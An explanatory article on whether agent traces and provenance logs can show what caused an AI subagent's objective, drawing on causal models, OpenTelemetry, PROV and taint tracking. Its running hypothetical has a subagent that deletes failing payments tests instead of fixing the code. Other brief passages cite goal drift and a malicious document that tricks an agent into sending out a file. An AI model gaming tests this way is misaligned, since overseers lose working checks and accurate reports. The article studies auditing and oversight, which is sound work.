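# Recorded message lineage and causal influence on an AI agent's objective

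## How a subagent gets its task, and what is asked about its objective

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and calls a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The program adds the tool's result to the text the model has read so far, and the model writes again. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as thought, action and observation, and defines context as the complete set of inputs an agent has at each step. For a language model, this is all the text it reads before it produces its next output.

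An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job and starts other agents to do the parts. A subagent is an agent started by another agent, with its own context and a written task. The software around them stores a trace of the run containing messages, tool calls, times, and a link from each subagent to the call that started it. A subagent's message lineage is the chain of recorded messages that leads to its task, which can be found by following those links backwards.

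People mostly search a trace because a subagent did something odd and they want to know where its objective came from. The lineage shows which messages came before the task, but it does not establish whether any of them caused the subagent to pursue that objective.

### What the subagent reads

Orchestrators assign tasks to subagents in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that breaks up a user's query and explains each part to a subagent. The engineers found that each explanation needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. At first they let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", which left room for subagents to pursue quite different things. One subagent studied the 2021 automotive chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's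 work on 2025 supply chains.

The task is also only part of what a subagent reads. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lists what a new subagent's context contains at the start:

- a system prompt of its own, meaning standing instructions that come before any task
- the task message, which the orchestrator composes
- guide files from the project, where developers write down their conventions
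- usually a snapshot of the state of the code repository
- any packaged instructions ("skills") that the subagent's definition names.

This list does not include the orchestrator's conversation with the user or the files the orchestrator has already read, except in a "fork", which copies the whole conversation. In its documentation for developers who build their own agents, Anthropic correctly calls the prompt string the only channel from parent to subagent, but the system prompt and the guide files arrive by other routes, even if the orchestrator never mentions them. Once the subagent is running, tool results and any further messages from the orchestrator also enter its context.

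The model uses all this to compute a score for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A sampler picks one token partly by chance, the program appends it to the context, and the process repeats. Anthropic's engineers report that their agents behave differently from run to run, even with identical prompts.

A subagent could in principle question an instruction before acting on it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect current models to comply with any instruction that does not trigger a safety filter or conflict with a system instruction. They call this range the zone of indifference, a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions a worker carries out without scrutiny. Small mismatches of intent can then pass unchecked down a chain of delegation.

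### The payments tests

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an orchestrator to get the payments tests passing before tonight's release. The operator, the company that runs the system, has put a line in every agent's system prompt telling it to keep computing costs low. The orchestrator starts a subagent and sends it the message "make the failing payments tests pass". The subagent's context also includes, from the start, the repository's guide for contributors. One line in the guide allows contributors to remove flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with no change in the code. The subagent runs the tests, reasons about them, and starts removing the ones that fail. The log links the subagent's run only to the orchestrator's message.

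Nobody asked for the tests to go. On the other hand, nothing in the orchestrator's six words rules it out, since a test suite does pass once the failing tests are gone. Several things could have pushed the subagent that way:

- The user's deadline. The subagent never read it, so it could have acted only through the orchestrator, for instance by making the message terse.
- The cost rule. Deleting a test uses less computing than finding a bug. The subagent read this rule directly, and so did the orchestrator.
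- The orchestrator's message, which names a result and leaves the method open.
- The guide. It permits removal, though only of flaky tests, and someone would have had to check whether these were flaky.
- Model dispositions, meaning what the model's trained weights incline it to do. A model whose training rewarded passing test runs might delete tests under many different prompts.
- The subagent's own reasoning. It may have seen a test pass once and fail once, concluded "flaky", and so brought the guide to bear on a task that never mentioned it.
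- Sampling chance. From the very same context, another run might have repaired the code.

Of these, the log has a link only for the orchestrator's message.

### Three things called "the objective"

It is easy to talk about "the subagent's objective" and slide between three different things.

The assigned task is the text of the subagent's instructions, here the orchestrator's six words. It can be read directly from the trace, without inference.

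The stated plan is what the subagent writes about its own intentions, perhaps "these tests look flaky, so I will remove them". A trace also contains this plan if the system stores the model's reasoning. But the plan is just another model output, and as Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, execution can depart from it. They use "goal drift" for cases where a temporary subgoal displaces the overall goal. In one of their examples, a verifier agent keeps rejecting answers that already meet the user's goal, because its role is to accept only answers that are beyond doubt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that language models readily contradict their own earlier assertions. When a model only converses, it is unclear which statement to believe, but an agent also takes actions that can be compared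 with its statements.

The pursued objective is the goal that best predicts what the subagent does across varied circumstances, whatever its assigned task says. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. In their example a mouse stands between two squares, one of which has cheese, with left and right equally likely. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The method takes the hypothesis "this mouse is after cheese", allows for every level of competence, and finds the version that predicts the mouse best, which here is a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. It then compares the average log-probability of that prediction with a coin flip's:

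(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the same goal with its sign flipped predicts its moves perfectly.

The mouse's objective can be inferred only if the cheese moves around. If the cheese were always on the left, "get the cheese" and "go left" would predict the mouse's behavior equally well. A single run of the payments subagent is ambiguous in the same way. Removing the failing tests fits both the goal of getting a passing run by the shortest route and the goal of clearing flaky tests out of the repository. To tell these goals apart, one could give the subagent a test that fails every time and would take hours to repair. An agent pursuing a passing run would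 remove it, while an agent clearing out flaky tests would leave it. If the test were flaky but happened to pass today, the first agent would leave it and the second would remove it. The trace therefore doesn't record which objective the subagent pursued, and estimating it requires further runs.

The estimate is uncertain even with many runs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, say that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to agents. They had a language model steer through small grid mazes to a goal square. In one variant they removed a door but left its key in the maze, so the key was useless. The agent reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, but it also picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. The objective "reach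 the goal square" therefore predicts the agent's behaviour very well but doesn't explain its moves towards the key. Arghal and colleagues also warn that an agent may fail at a goal because it lacks the ability, and that an agent with a different goal may behave well when that is useful to it. They therefore also decoded the model's internal activations to look for maps and plans.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and is only a fit between a formal model and the system it describes. If so, a pursued objective is the best-fitting description among the goals and circumstances someone tested. Most of the causal question remains despite this limit, because removing the line about flaky tests from the guide either changes the subagent's behaviour or does not, however its goal is described.

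### Variables, interventions and counterfactuals

Claims of that sort can be expressed in a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each. The equations determine what would happen if someone set any of the variables by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level depends on whether the gas is connected and where the knob is set, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether there is any meat on the grill. If the gas is connected, the knob is on high, the igniter is on and there is meat on the grill, the meat comes out well done.

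An intervention sets one variable directly and leaves the equations for the other variables unchanged. Suppose someone makes the flame burn low regardless of the knob's setting. The meat comes out rare, but the knob stays on high because changes travel only forwards along the arrows. In a drawing of the model, the intervention removes the arrows that point into the flame.

Language-model agents fit this mould fairly well. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, write an agent's action as a function of its current prompt, the model's parameters and random noise. They include the parameters among the variables on purpose, so that one can intervene on them too. For the payments subagent the model might look like this, with each arrow running from what may matter to what it may matter for:

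```
deadline, cost rule, orchestrator's weights, chance
    → orchestrator's message

orchestrator's message, cost rule, guide, subagent's weights, sampling noise
    → subagent's reasoning

subagent's reasoning, orchestrator's message, cost rule, guide, subagent's weights
    → pursued objective
```

The deadline, the cost rule, the guide, the weights and the two sources of chance are exogenous variables, meaning that their values come from outside the causal model. The model's equations determine the endogenous variables, which are the message, the reasoning and the pursued objective. (In this literature, "context" means a setting of the exogenous variables, not the text a language model reads.) Sampling noise acts through the reasoning, since each token the language model writes becomes part of what it reads next.

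An arrow from one variable to another means only that, under some setting of the other variables, changing the first would change the second. The arrow from the guide to the reasoning is correct if changing the guide would change the reasoning in some circumstances, even if on this occasion the subagent would have removed the tests anyway.

One could intervene on the orchestrator's message by replacing it with, say, "repair the payments code so that its tests pass" and starting subagents from there with nothing else changed. The deadline could then no longer affect them. One could also intervene on the guide by deleting the line about flaky tests. In either case, one would compare the share of runs in which a subagent removes tests with the share under the original text.

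A counterfactual question is about a run that took place, such as whether this subagent would have kept the tests if the guide had not mentioned them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) emphasizes that counterfactuals differ from interventions. Answering a counterfactual question requires keeping the sampling noise of the original run, changing only the factor in question, and working out what follows.

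Rates alone do not determine how many removals happened because of the line. If subagents remove the tests in 60 runs out of 100 with the line in the guide and in 40 out of 100 without it, the line clearly matters. But the same two rates are consistent with anywhere from a third to all of the 60 runs with removals going the other way without the line. The share is a third if the line never prevents a removal, but it could be all of them if the 40 removals without the line come from exactly those draws of the noise that give no removal with it.

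Narrowing this down requires an assumption about how the noise works. The usual method rewrites the sampler so that it adds a random number to each token's score and takes the token with the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this method because it has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that if a change raises the relative odds of the token the model actually produced, the model still produces that token. This assumption is reasonable, but no number of fresh runs would confirm it. One also cannot recover the noise exactly from the output, as Pona and colleagues note, so the answer remains a probability.

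They also object to working token by token. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene with a lion, option 2 is to face the animal. A method that keeps the same token predicts a brave agent, even though the agent was cautious with the bear. Objectives also depend on meaning. If the guide had been silent and the subagent had disabled the tests instead of deleting them, most of the words would differ, but the objective might well be the same.

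A single step back through the log shows that the orchestrator's message preceded the payments subagent's task. What caused the subagent to have the objective it had is a separate question. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims of actual causation, such as that one man's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer. The question about the subagent's objective is one of actual causation, because it concerns one subagent on one evening. Any answer to it depends on what would have happened in runs that nobody carried out.

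## What a log records: order, parent links, derivation and authority

The log links the payments subagent's run to the orchestrator's message. A reader can take that link to mean that the message came first, that the orchestrator's call started the run, that the subagent derived its changes from the message, or that it had permission to make them. These are four different relations, and a log can record one without the others.

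### Order

Computers on a network have clocks that disagree slightly, so "earlier" needs a definition that doesn't depend on clocks. The usual one dates from 1978, when Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, described a system as a set of processes that send each other messages. Each process is a sequence of events, and sending or receiving a message is an event. "Happened before", written →, is the smallest relation that obeys three rules:

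1. Within a single process, a → b whenever a stands earlier in the sequence than b.
2. Between processes, a → b whenever one process sends a message at a and another receives it at b.
3. The relation carries along a chain, so a → b and b → c together give a → c.

"Smallest" means that two events are ordered only if the rules require it. If neither a → b nor b → a holds, the events are concurrent, regardless of their clock times.

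With the user's session, the orchestrator and the subagent as the processes, the payments run contains this chain:

```
user sends the request, with the deadline
    → orchestrator receives the request
    → orchestrator sends "make the failing payments tests pass"
    → subagent receives the message
    → subagent runs the tests
    → subagent removes a test
```

By the third rule, the user's request happened before the removal, even though the subagent never read the deadline. Everything the orchestrator did before it sent the message also happened before the removal, including opening any files about unrelated parts of the code. Anything the orchestrator did between sending the message and receiving a reply is concurrent with the removal, as long as nothing else reached the subagent in the meantime.

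On Lamport's reading, a → b means that a could have influenced b, while neither of two concurrent events can have influenced the other. The relation is therefore most useful for ruling out causes. Suppose that while the subagent was working, the orchestrator wrote in its own reasoning that flaky tests should be removed. That remark cannot explain a removal concurrent with it. But the relation does not distinguish among the many events that did happen before the removal.

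Ruling out influence is safe only if the log covers every channel. In an example of Lamport's, someone enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another computer. The system may well put the second request first, because the phone call is not one of its events, and no method that uses only the system's own events can guarantee the right order. Agents that share a repository have the same problem. Suppose another subagent, working in parallel, adds the line about flaky tests to the contributors' guide, and the payments subagent then reads it. In a trace that holds only the messages between agents, the edit and the removal look concurrent, so an investigator would wrongly dismiss the edit. Recording file reads and writes as events would fix this case, but it would not help if a developer wrote the line two years ago, because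 that commit happened before the run and has no event in its trace. The model's training also happened before the run and is missing from the trace.

Timestamps alone do not establish that one event could have affected another. Lamport's logical clocks give event a a lower number than event b whenever a happened before b (a → b), but a lower number does not imply a → b. Sorting a log by time also puts concurrent events in an order, which another set of equally correct clocks could reverse.

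### Parent links

Most agent traces now follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data about running software. It records each operation as a span, which has a name, start and finish times, attributes and a parent span's ID. In the payments case, the orchestrator's call to its agent tool would be one span, with the subagent's model requests and test commands nested under it.

OpenTelemetry's *Overview* captions a diagram of parent and child spans "Causal relationships between Spans in a single Trace". That description is fair for the software tracing was originally used on. When a web server queries a database, the query largely determines what the database does, so whatever started the operation also explains most of it. A call that starts a subagent explains why the subagent runs, but what the subagent does depends on everything in its context.

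The parent field also holds only one parent. When several operations jointly trigger another, such as when many requests feed one batch job, OpenTelemetry recommends leaving the field empty and using links instead. A span can have any number of links, and OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes a link as "implying a causal relationship". But links, like parent fields, point to spans, which are recorded operations. The cost rule and the guide are texts that the software loaded when the subagent started, so there is no span to link to unless the instrumentation records that loading as a separate operation.

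OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for agents. A span for invoking an agent must name the operation and the model's provider. It should also carry the agent's name, identifier and version where these exist, and the random seed if the request included one. The chat history is opt-in, as are the system instructions in the span for creating an agent, so a trace can fully follow the conventions and still not contain the orchestrator's six words. These rules may change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The newer version also has a "plan" operation, though Wang notes that the spans do not expose a model's private reasoning.

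In an April 2026 proposal to the standard, *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans*, Krishnachaitanyakc wrote that a parent link "shows temporal containment, not semantic intent". If agent B's span sits inside agent A's, then B ran while A was running, but A may not have delegated anything to B. The proposal would add a field with two values, one for an agent that another agent invoked and one for everything else. A draft included a third value for orchestrators, but the proposal dropped it because software cannot reliably tell an orchestrator from any other agent. With the new field, the payments trace would record that an agent started the subagent, which nesting alone does not guarantee.

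The main products record roughly the same information. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reported in October that Anthropic had added OpenTelemetry export to its developer platform. OpenAI lets developers download an agent session's traces in the same format. Tracing in Claude Code is still in beta and off by default. When it is on, a subagent's spans nest under the tool call that started it, so the whole chain of delegation appears as one trace. *Claude Code*, a guide from the monitoring company Last9, adds that the subagent's model requests carry the identifiers of both the subagent and its parent.

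Claude Code also writes session files to disk, with a separate file for each subagent. Within a file, each message points to the one before it. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter* reports a check of 60 main files and 2,851 subagent files that found no such pointer from one file to another. Tracing a subagent's messages backwards therefore stops at the first line of its file. According to Pearce's *Inside the subagent trace file*, the parent's file has a single field that links to the subagent's file, an identifier that matches that file's name. A comparison by lvwerra lists another link, the tool call's identifier, which is stored in a small file beside the subagent's. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gives each subagent its own thread, whose header names the parent thread. The parent's file also records the follow-up tasks and messages that the parent sent later, which enter the subagent's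 context as well.

Claude Code also labels every turn a subagent takes with the subagent's type and, where they apply, the outside tool the turn dealt with and the skill it ran under. Pearce's *What launched this turn?* calls this provenance and describes it as an annotation of how the software routed the turn. A skill's name on a turn means that the skill was active, but the turn might have come out the same without it.

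### Use, generation and derivation

PROV is a general vocabulary for provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) builds it from entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent, in PROV's sense, bears some responsibility for what happens, and may be a person, an organisation or running software.

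| PROV relation | Meaning | In the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to make use of an entity | The subagent's run used the task message, the cost rule, the guide and the old test suite |
| was generated by | An activity finished producing a new entity | The run generated the reasoning text and the reduced test suite |
| was derived from | Someone or something transformed or updated one entity into another, or built the new one on the old | The reduced suite was derived from the old suite |
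| was influenced by | Any of the other relations in this table holds, or one of several more | The run was influenced by the guide, because it used the guide |
| acted on behalf of | One agent gave another authority and responsibility for an activity, and kept some responsibility for the outcome | The subagent acted on behalf of the orchestrator |

A good log directly supports the entries for use and generation. PROV defines use so that an entity could not have affected an activity before the activity used it. These entries therefore rule out some possible influences, much as happened-before does.

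Derivation is harder to establish. The reduced suite plainly came from the old one, but it is not obvious whether it also came from the guide. The run used the guide and generated the suite, so a chain of use and generation connects the two. Moreau and Missier call such a chain necessary for derivation but "not sufficient", because some form of influence must also occur during the activities. In their example, an artist mixes some paint while working on a picture but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used that paint and generated the picture, yet people would not normally say that the picture derives from the paint. Similarly, the software showed the subagent the line about flaky tests, but the subagent may have removed the tests for some other reason.

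PROV gives no test for telling the two cases apart. It "does not attempt to specify the conditions under which derivations exist" and assumes that someone has already established each derivation by unspecified means. This is sensible for a general data format, because derivation works differently for different kinds of things. But it means that a derivation arrow in an agent's log is only as reliable as the method used to draw it. If a program draws an arrow from every text in the context to every output, its arrows carry no more information than the entries for use and generation.

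The word "influence" adds to the confusion because it has two senses. In the passage about paint, derivation requires influence as well as use and generation. *Semantics of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, 2013) uses the word for a broad class that contains every usage, generation, derivation and delegation. In that broad sense, the guide influenced the subagent's run as soon as the run used it, even if the line about flaky tests made no difference.

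Cheney also associates each derivation with a path that runs back from the newer entity to the activity that generated it, then to an older entity which that activity used, and so on for as many steps as necessary. A bare statement that one entity was derived from another may fit several paths. For example, "The reduced suite was derived from the user's request" could refer to a path through the orchestrator's message or one through a shared notes file that the orchestrator wrote and the subagent read.

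PROV allows an idea to be an entity, so someone could record the objective the subagent pursued and state that it was derived from the orchestrator's message. That record could pass the standard's validity rules. Cheney shows that a record is valid exactly when some possible history would make all its statements true together, so a rival record that derived the objective from the guide could also be valid. PROV also lets a record include a plan, meaning the steps an agent intended to take to reach a goal, but it puts no requirements on what a plan contains. A logging program would most likely enter the assigned task as the plan, because it already has that text.

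### Authority

"Acted on behalf of" concerns permission and responsibility, which may not match the order of events or the parent links. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, June 2026) defines a delegation as a lasting authorisation that a user or service gives to an agent. One delegation can cover actions in many unconnected traces, for instance when an agent retries a failed step an hour later, and a single trace can contain actions under several delegations. Mishra and Sharad ask whether someone with the logs can work out which actions belonged to which delegation.

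In the paper's small example, one agent works across the file store Drive, the chat service Slack and the wiki Confluence, with two delegations in force at the same time. The log contains six events in two traces. The table gives three ways to assign the events to delegations 1 and 2. The first two follow the paper's rules. One rule assigns everything in trace A to delegation 1, and the other assigns it everything done in Drive.

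| Event | Action | Trace | By trace | By tool | A third way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive: read | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Slack: read | B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Drive: read | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Confluence: read | B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Slack: post | B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Drive: write | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mishra and Sharad present their two rules as different assignments, but the rules give the same assignment for these six events because the three Drive actions are exactly the three actions in trace A. The last column makes a small change that preserves their point. Delegation 1 may have been to update a report from the wiki and delegation 2 to answer a question on Slack, in which case the Confluence page belongs with the Drive files. If each event belongs to exactly one of the two delegations, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible assignments, and the log is the same under all of them. The paper's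 second example needs no change. Its five events in Docs and Slack, each in its own trace, make one job if grouped by time, two if grouped by tool and five if grouped by trace.

The general result, called non-identifiability, concerns a log with three parts: the set of events E, the causal links between them, and a function that gives each event its attributes, such as who acted, on what and with what outcome. A relation R between the set of delegations and E assigns events to delegations. If the attributes do not encode which delegation an event belongs to, there are two different relations R and R′ that produce exactly the same log, so nobody can recover R from the log alone. The proof takes any such log, picks two delegations and assigns the events to them in two different ways. The log stays the same because nothing in it depends on the assignment.

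The proposition depends almost entirely on the assumption that events carry no delegation label. It no longer applies if an organisation issues separate credentials for every delegation and logs them, because the credentials in the event attributes then identify the delegation. Even where the proposition applies, a good guess may be possible, since some of the 64 assignments are much more plausible than others. How often guesses would be wrong depends on how tangled the work is. In simulated workloads that Mishra and Sharad designed as a stress test, the median delegation was scattered over 35 causally unconnected groups of events in one workflow and 55 in another, but was contained in a single group in a third.

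Their remedy is to attach the label when the action happens. A gateway between the agents and their tools stamps each call with a delegation identifier tied to an authenticated user or service, or marks it as unbound if there is none. When an agent starts a subagent, the gateway records the new delegation as a child of the old one, so a search for actions under the user's delegation also finds the subagent's. Calls that bypass the gateway leave no such record.

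Suppose that in the payments case the orchestrator also had a standing delegation from the repository's owner to clear out flaky tests, and was working on both jobs that evening. Removing a flaky test would be clearly allowed under the owner's delegation but doubtful under the user's. An investigator would need a label on the action to tell whose permission the subagent was using, and even then wouldn't know why it removed the test. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge this limit. If a malicious document tricks an agent into sending out a file, their system records the action under the user's delegation, because the agent used the user's authority to do it.

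### What a well-kept log establishes

A log can show which texts reached the subagent and which, such as the user's deadline, did not, if it stores the full input to each model request and not only the task message.

The log can establish the order of events within each agent, and between agents wherever it records the channel they used. According to Apache SkyWalking, Claude Code only appends to a session file, which helps preserve that order.

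A log preserves the exact wording only if someone turned on content recording and saved the version of each file that the subagent read. A link to the contributors' guide is little help if a developer has since edited the guide. PROV handles such changes by treating a thing in two different states as two entities, so a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge each get their own entry.

The log has to record authorisation at the time of the action, and it matters who writes the entry. Mishra and Sharad rely on the fields that the gateway fills in and treat anything the agent adds about its own task as an untrusted hint.

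With such a log, an investigator of the payments tests would know that the subagent had the orchestrator's six words, the cost rule and the line about flaky tests in its context before it removed the first test. The investigator would also know whose authority the subagent was using. The log would record the same relation between each of the three texts and the removal.

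## Why a path in the log does not prove influence

A detailed log links the removed tests to the orchestrator's message, the cost rule and the guide in the same way, so these paths alone don't show which of the three influenced the removal. People who study data provenance and computer break-ins faced the same problem long before language-model agents existed, and some measured how often lists of causes drawn from such paths are wrong.

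### From a provenance graph to a causal model

The Open Provenance Model, a forerunner of PROV, described its arrows as linking causes to effects, but it did not define them mathematically, so that description could not be checked. Cheney (2010), in *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, gave the arrows a mathematical meaning by turning a provenance graph into a structural causal model.

His graphs consist of artifacts and processes, which correspond to PROV's entities and activities. The conversion takes three steps:

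1. Give each process a function that computes its output from the artifacts it used.
2. Treat every artifact that no process generated as an exogenous variable.
3. Set every other artifact equal to the output of the process that generated it.

In Cheney's cake example, mixing uses water, sugar, eggs, flour and butter, and baking uses the batter and a pan. If each function returns "success" only when all its inputs are present, no cake is made without the pan. Cheney also gives each step an error variable to represent mishaps such as an exploding oven. A causal model of an agent could include sampling noise in the same way.

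The graph itself has only arrows and the values from one run, so the functions have to come from somewhere else. Cheney distinguishes three degrees to which a record can match the real process, and illustrates the difference with a two-line program:

```
Y := X + 1
Z := Y * 2
```

Suppose X was 3, so that Y was 4 and Z was 8. A pointwise approximation only has to reproduce those values. A local approximation also has to predict what would have happened in the same run if someone had set Y or Z by hand. A global approximation has to do all this for every value of X.

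| Record of the run with X = 3 | Z in the run itself | Z if someone sets Y to 10 | Z if X is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise: Y := 4; Z := 8 | 8, correct | 8, should be 20 | 8, should be 12 |
| Local: Y := 4; Z := Y * 2 | 8, correct | 20, correct | 8, should be 12 |
| Global: Y := X + 1; Z := Y * 2 | 8, correct | 20, correct | 12, correct |

The pointwise record has every value correct but contains no dependences. A global record may not exist. In Cheney's example, a program computes (x + y)ᵘ, and the graph may contain only addition and multiplication. For u = 2 the graph multiplies x + y by itself, and for u = 3 it multiplies the result by x + y again, but no single graph works for every u.

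An ordinary agent trace is a pointwise record. It contains the orchestrator's message, the subagent's reasoning and the deletion as fixed values, like the 4 and the 8. Working out what the subagent would have done with a different message requires at least a local record, because the run itself produced the message. Working out what would have happened without the guide's line about flaky tests requires more than a local record, because the guide was an input to the run.

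For an agent, the missing function is the language model together with its sampler. Cheney considered storing the whole program with its inputs, so that anyone could rerun it and vary the inputs. He thought this "nearly useless as an explanation" for people who can't debug the program, and noted that the computing environment changes over time. This is also a problem for agents, because a provider may withdraw the model.

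### What following links catches

Under the Open Provenance Model's rules for adding arrows, if a process used item y and generated item x, then x was derived from y. (PROV later dropped this inference, as Moreau and Missier's unused paint illustrates.) Derivations could also be chained over any number of steps. Cheney asked whether these rules find actual causes, as defined by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their definition looks for a change to a possible cause that would have changed the outcome, possibly with other variables also set by hand.

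His answer was that the rules are "complete, but unsound". Every actual cause lies on some path of links, so following all the links backwards will reach it. But the search also reaches items that caused nothing.

Suppose the second line of the arithmetic were Z := Y * V, with V equal to 0. The process that computed Z used Y, and the process that computed Y used X, so under the rules, Z is derived from X, Y and V. But only V caused Z to be 0, because Z would have been 0 whatever X and Y were.

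Cheney also argued that better rules of the same kind would not solve the problem. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz had shown in 2002 that deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-hard, even when every variable is either true or false. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and no known method solves them in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The provenance rules are a form of Datalog, a simple query language whose queries always finish in polynomial time. So rules like these cannot compute actual causes in general, unless P = NP.

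This argument is about the worst case. A subagent's context may hold only a dozen separate texts, which gives 4,096 ways to keep or drop them, and most of the computation would go into running the model that many times. The multiplication example shows a more basic problem. Y is a cause of Z only when V is 1, but the arrows are the same when V is 0, so a rule that uses only the arrows has to give the same answer in both cases.

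Cheney wrote that another theory of causation might lead to different conclusions. His result also assumes that the graph contains every true dependency, because he defines a causal graph so that each variable's function depends only on the variables with arrows into it. Agent logs often omit dependencies, for instance when no span records the loading of the guide. Someone who follows the links can then miss a real cause as well as identify false ones.

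### Dependence explosion

Investigators of computer break-ins usually start from a symptom, such as an unknown program running on a machine, and follow the operating system's log backwards through processes, files and network connections. The log records what each process read and wrote, but not how it used what it read, so to be safe, investigators have to assume that every output depended on every earlier input. For a program that runs for hours, this assumption produces an enormous number of links, most of them false, a problem called dependence explosion.

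*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a realistic case in which a user visited 11 websites and viewed 14 emails in 29 minutes. One of the emails contained a link to a malicious program. Tracing that program back through the log led to the Firefox browser and then to 225 network connections, only one of which was malicious.

Timestamps did not help because Firefox queues its file writes. Between the visit to the malicious page and the file's appearance on disk, 21 harmless connections were active. The connection closest in time to the write was to Google. An earlier method that cut the run into segments at each network read reduced the graph from 354 links to 145, but also lost the path to the phishing email.

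The BEEP system divides a program's long run into units, one for each pass through its event-handling loop, and tracks which units pass data to each other through memory. This left 23 links, including the path from the right email to the malicious program. Across three test attacks, BEEP's graphs were on average about 41 times smaller than those from the ordinary log.

Shao, Zou and colleagues (2025) report in *PROGQL* that existing techniques still rely mainly on happened-before relations and often produce graphs with more than a million edges. According to a survey cited in *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), technical managers who handle security products wanted graphs with 10 to 100 edges.

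### Links inside a program

Taint trackers might help remove the false links. These tools mark an input and follow the mark from one computation to the next inside the program. Most of them follow data dependences, where one statement uses a value that another computed, rather than control dependences, where a test decides whether a statement runs at all.

*Strict Control Dependence and Its Effect on Dynamic Information Flow Analyses* (Bao, Zheng and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a program that sets an output to 1 if a secret number equals 1000. The program never copies the secret into the output, but anyone who sees the 1 knows the secret. If the program instead tests whether the secret is greater than 1000, seeing the 1 reveals very little. An analysis that ignores control dependences therefore misses the leak in the first program, while one that tracks them all also flags the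 second, which leaks very little.

Both failures occur in a chess program that reads the position of the pieces from a line of text. If the tool tracks only data dependences, it identifies no character of the text as a source of the pawn on square c7. If it also tracks every control dependence, it identifies the whole text as the source. Three characters actually determine the pawn: one starts a new row, one skips two squares and one stands for a pawn.

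To measure such errors, Bao and colleagues changed each input in turn to every other possible value and kept the rest fixed. They counted the input as a true source of an output only if every change altered the output or made it disappear. So they judged correctness by intervention, even though they were studying better ways to track links. Averaged over eight programs, tracking data dependences alone missed 75.10% of the true sources. When all control dependences were included, 44.75% of the reported sources were false. Their own method tracks only control dependences like the one in the program that tests for exactly 1000. It missed 7.38% of the true sources, and 7.81% of the sources it reported were false.

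### A second, altered run

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *LDX*, cite rounder figures from that work, reporting that ignoring control dependence misses 80% of strong causes, while tracking all of it means that 45% of the detected causes are weak. They call an input a strong cause if any change to it would change the output, and a weak cause if several of its values give the same output. They concluded that program links are a poor stand-in for causation and that testing for dependence directly is better.

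The LDX system runs two copies of a program at once. It alters chosen inputs in the second copy, typically by one unit, and checks whether the outputs differ. Two runs can also differ by accident, so the second copy reuses the results that the first got from the operating system, such as clock readings. If the altered input sends the second copy down a different branch, LDX uses counts of the system calls in both copies to realign them where the branches rejoin.

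In one LDX example, a payroll program reads an employee's job title and sends the amount of a pay rise to a remote site. When LDX changes the job title from staff to manager, the program sends a different amount, so LDX reports that the job title has leaked. Many taint trackers would miss the leak because no value passes directly from the job title to the amount.

Across 22 programs, LDX found 340 outputs that depended on the chosen inputs. The taint tracker TaintGrind found 107 of them (31.47%) and libdft found 68 (20%). The paper's introduction swaps these two percentages. Kwon and colleagues checked that all 340 were strong dependences, but the total includes only what LDX found, so the comparison cannot reveal anything LDX missed, such as information that leaks through a program's running time. LDX alters all the chosen inputs together, so a difference in the output shows that at least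 one of them mattered. Finding out which takes separate runs.

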